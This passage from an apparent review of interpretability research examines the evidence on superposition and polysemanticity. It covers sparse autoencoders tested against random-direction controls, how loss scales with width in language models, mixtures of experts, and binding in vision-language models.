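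Several latents can also divide up a single feature. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models represent the months as points on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Changing the activity in that subspace changed the models' answers to questions about months. A sparse autoencoder could have a separate latent for each month, which would suggest 12 features in two dimensions, although two numbers are enough to specify any position on the circle. Researchers still disagree about whether the circle is one feature or a set of correlated features represented in few dimensions.

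### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to activate an average of 20 at a time, then checked how many features had a latent with nearly the same direction.

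When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activities but found almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, which allows exactly 20 latents to be active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features' directions, and the other types reconstructed the same activities in different ways. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the fourth type recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common ones.

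The researchers then studied real language models, where no one knows the true features. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the latents' directions stayed fixed at their random initial values. In the second, the directions could change, but each had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the weights that determine when each latent becomes active stayed random, except for the threshold.

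The table gives two of their measures for Gemma-2-2B. The causal editing score measures whether changing the latents can change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The two columns are for different types of autoencoder.

| Version | Share of variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
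| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions frozen | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Activation weights frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Keeping the directions near their random start also made little difference to how well a language model could describe the latents in words. Predictions of when a latent would be active, based on these descriptions, were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the fully trained version. In one comparison of how well a single latent identifies a concept, even completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

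The result for directions that barely moved is less damaging than it sounds, because these latents could still have learned a good deal about the features. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting position can turn by 37 degrees, which is enough for an overlap of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that position. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely is a stricter control, and it lowered both scores in the table substantially, so trained directions do contain something that random ones lack.

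Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the standard tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The criticism still matters for the question of capacity, because a latent can have a clear description and a useful effect without matching a feature of the network. A large number of interpretable latents therefore does not establish that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

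### Loss and width in language models

A language model's output layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the tokens are a natural set of features to count. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this layer to examine whether superposition explains why larger language models have lower loss.

They began with a toy autoencoder much like that of Elhage and colleagues, but some features occurred more often than others. The largest version had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled how much the features shared dimensions by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop its rarer features, while a reversed version, which pushed every feature's vector toward a length of 1, made it keep all of its features.

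If a network drops features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency, so the effect of width depends on how common the rarer features are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2. As the layer's width m grows, the network drops fewer features and the loss falls roughly as 1/m^0.2, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

If the network keeps all its features, most of the loss comes from interference, and the average squared overlap between many evenly spread directions is about 1/m, where m is the network's width. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, whatever the exact feature frequencies. In three large toy networks with very different frequency distributions, the loss fell as a power of m with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, all close to the predicted 1. The prediction fails if common features are far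 more common than rare ones. In that case, the network gives the common features more room and crowds the rare ones together.

Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, on four collections of text. The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a, where the constant could differ for each family and collection but the second term was the same for all. The constant covers loss that greater width cannot remove, such as loss from the unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

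These exponents are close to the prediction for a network that shares its dimensions. Token frequencies also fall in the range where the toy model predicts an exponent of 1. But depth could also produce a similar exponent, since wider language models usually have more layers. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52. If the number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, a model twice as wide has about 1.4 times as many layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall in loss should come from the added depth, but they do not measure its effect separately.

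The direct evidence of sharing comes from the weights of the output layer. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the model's width m, and every token in the models examined had a direction of nonzero length. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit with a line.

There are more features than dimensions, as the first condition requires, but the models' designers chose both the vocabulary size and the width, so the tokens had to share dimensions unless the network left most of them unrepresented. The fall in overlap with added width meets the second condition, but it is not a sign of anything the network has learned, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For 50,000 evenly spread tokens, geometry alone raises the feature capacity of each from 0.02 at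 1,000 dimensions to 0.08 at 4,000.

Sharing is also easy in the output layer, since only one token comes next at each position in the text. The inner layers may have to represent many features at once, and as Shi and colleagues note, Liu and colleagues did not measure them. Their results make it plausible that limited width makes language models less accurate through interference, but they do not show how much the inner layers share or whether wider inner layers would share less.

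### Adding units

Some experiments change the width or the number of units more directly. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. If the directions for different classes overlap, an attacker can change many parts of the input slightly, and the resulting interference adds up in favor of the wrong class.

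In networks trained on artificial data, where the researchers knew the features, widening the layer until it had as many dimensions as classes made the directions settle at right angles. All 1,000 attempted attacks then failed. The scarcity account predicts this effect. In vision transformers trained on photographs, attacks followed the pattern of overlaps more closely as the layer became narrower. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers compared attacks with overlaps at the output and did not identify features in the inner layers.

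Kong and colleagues (2026; also described by Shi and colleagues) split each unit into several units with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks with logical rules, the units became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate. The gains were largest where each unit had served many features. The same change improved several kinds of image classifier. Adding units can therefore reduce sharing even without adding connections.

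Splitting the units at random worked almost as well as splitting them according to which features they represented. This fits the idea that sharing a unit is harmful in itself. It doesn't show why the features shared units, since extra units would also separate features that had ended up on the same unit by accident.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) varies the number of connections in small language models. In the sparse models, training forces most weights to be zero. For each of several tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform it. At the same loss on ordinary text, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

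With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing the total improved this trade-off. This is consistent with networks sharing units less when they have more capacity, but circuit size does not measure how much features share units. A circuit might shrink because its units have become more selective, or because each unit has fewer connections.

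### Dividing a layer among experts

Many language models now contain mixtures of experts, in which a router selects a few small subnetworks, called experts, to run on each token. The other experts don't run on that token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. In an ordinary layer, every unit runs on every input, so giving each feature its own unit takes a lot of computation. If only the active units use computation, dedicated units can require no more of it than shared ones.

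*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea in toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. One network was dense, meaning it used all 20 dimensions for every input. The others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the more experts a network had, the fewer it stored.

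The dense network and the networks divided into experts had the same total width, so a shortage of dimensions cannot by itself explain why the networks with experts shared less. Features in different experts do not interfere, because their directions lie in separate spaces. But dividing the layer also makes each expert narrow, and an expert with one dimension can store at most two rarely active features without confusing them. The dense network had more room to arrange its features, and its reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower despite more sharing, although this gap closed as the number of experts grew.

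Part of the trend among the experts may also come from how Chaudhari and colleagues calculate features per dimension. They weight each expert by how much the network uses it, then divide by the number of experts active at once. If the weights already add up to 1, as their description suggests, the division alone lowers the score of networks that use more experts at once. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts used one, two and five at a time, respectively. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network does not have this problem, since both scores are divided by one.

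In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) probed units in 12 full-size language models, using the same kind of probing as Gurnee and colleagues. They tested 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, mathematical typesetting and ordinary text, and trained probes on between 1 and 64 units for each concept. In models with experts, a single unit often identified the concept almost as well as many units together. In dense models, single units did much worse, and probes needed more units to do as well.

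The difference does not seem to come from the number of parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only 1 billion of them for each token, and its units were better at identifying concepts. Among models with experts, those that used a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

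However, the probes may exaggerate the difference. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best result for each concept. A dense model has only one candidate per layer, so a model with many experts has more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. The router may already send most tokens with a given property to the same expert, so a high score may partly reflect the routing.

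That filtering can affect the score. Herbst and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive examples it detects. A probe that labels every example positive has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the examples are positive, but 0.95 if 90% are. Unless the examples remain balanced after filtering, a high score may partly reflect the router's selection of examples. Comparing each probe with one that labels every example positive would show how much the unit adds.

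If the result holds up under such a check, it will show that dividing the work among experts makes units more selective, but not that overlap has decreased. A layer can have selective units for the 58 tested concepts and still represent thousands of others along overlapping directions. Herbst and colleagues studied large models but measured only how well units identify concepts. Chaudhari and colleagues did measure overlap, in toy models only.

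Experiments that change the number of units or experts show that design affects sharing, but not how much of the sharing in an ordinary language model comes from scarcity. Shi and colleagues conclude that no one has measured how much scarce dimensions, rotated directions and chance during training each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Researchers could begin to separate these contributions by training one language model at several widths, with the same depth and data and several sets of starting weights, but they would still need a reliable way to identify the features.

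### Scenes with several objects

Width is only one of the limits on a large network. The network may also have to track which features belong to which object, as in the earlier example of the coloured shapes. Researchers call this the binding problem, and it occurs when vision-language models answer questions about images of realistic scenes.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that these models become noticeably worse at matching objects with their features when a scene contains several objects, especially if the objects are crowded together or have features in common. It cites several studies, including *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell and colleagues, 2024). We would expect more errors with common features if the models represented colours and shapes separately and those representations blended. If the number of objects were the only difficulty,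 it should not matter whether two of them were the same colour.

The supporting studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how the strongest models of 2026 perform. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) still described binding failures as persistent, but they also found a mechanism that prevents some of these failures. The models assign each object an index based on its place in the image, not its appearance. If "red" and "square" have one index and "blue" and "circle" have another, the model can tell that the square is red and the circle is blue. Binding errors occurred when this mechanism failed.

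An index lets a network represent several objects at once without a selective unit for every combination of colour and shape. The network can use the same representation of red for any object, as long as it also represents where the red object is. Botvinick and Plaut's codes similarly combined each item with its position in a list. But the indices have to remain distinct, which may become harder in a crowded scene.

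Transformers can also reduce the load by keeping a separate activation vector for each token or image patch, so two objects in different places need not share a vector. A single vector that summarises the whole image lacks this advantage. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* therefore measures binding information both in such a summary and in the full set of patches. For a transformer, the relevant load is the number of features active in one vector, which may be much smaller than the number of objects in the scene.

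The results of these studies of vision-language models concern answers, indices and the information available to a decoder. None of the studies measures how selective the units are, or how much the feature directions overlap, as the number of objects rises. A model that confuses the colours of two objects might have units that respond to many unrelated things, or it might have perfectly selective units for red, blue, circle and square, as the shared code in the earlier example does.

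Liu and colleagues varied the load in their toy networks by raising the average number of features active at once from 1 to about 7.5, out of 1,000. The loss grew roughly in proportion, and the benefit of extra width stayed the same. But they used weight decay to set the degree of sharing, so the experiment shows how load affects the loss at a given level of sharing, not how load changes the code a network would learn if sharing were not set this way.

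Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks to reproduce each input after a delay. Much of the analysis covers networks with only two units. During the delay, the network has to hold each feature's values from several successive moments. With a delay of two steps, for instance, it needs room for three values of every feature it keeps.

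| Delay | Features kept | Values to hold (features × moments) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 5 | 5 |
| 1 step | 3 | 6 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 6 |
| 3 steps | 1 | 4 |

As the delay grew, the networks usually either kept a feature for the whole period or dropped it altogether. The number of values to hold stayed between four and six, so the two units continued to share even after the network had dropped most of its features. A longer delay raises both the number of things to represent (d) and the average number active at once (k), so the experiment does not separate their effects. The table also covers only the arrangements that Sharma and colleagues analysed, which appeared in about 8% to 54% of the trained networks, depending on how rare the features were. A similar analysis of a vision-language model would require tracking a known set of features while adding objects to the scene one at a time.
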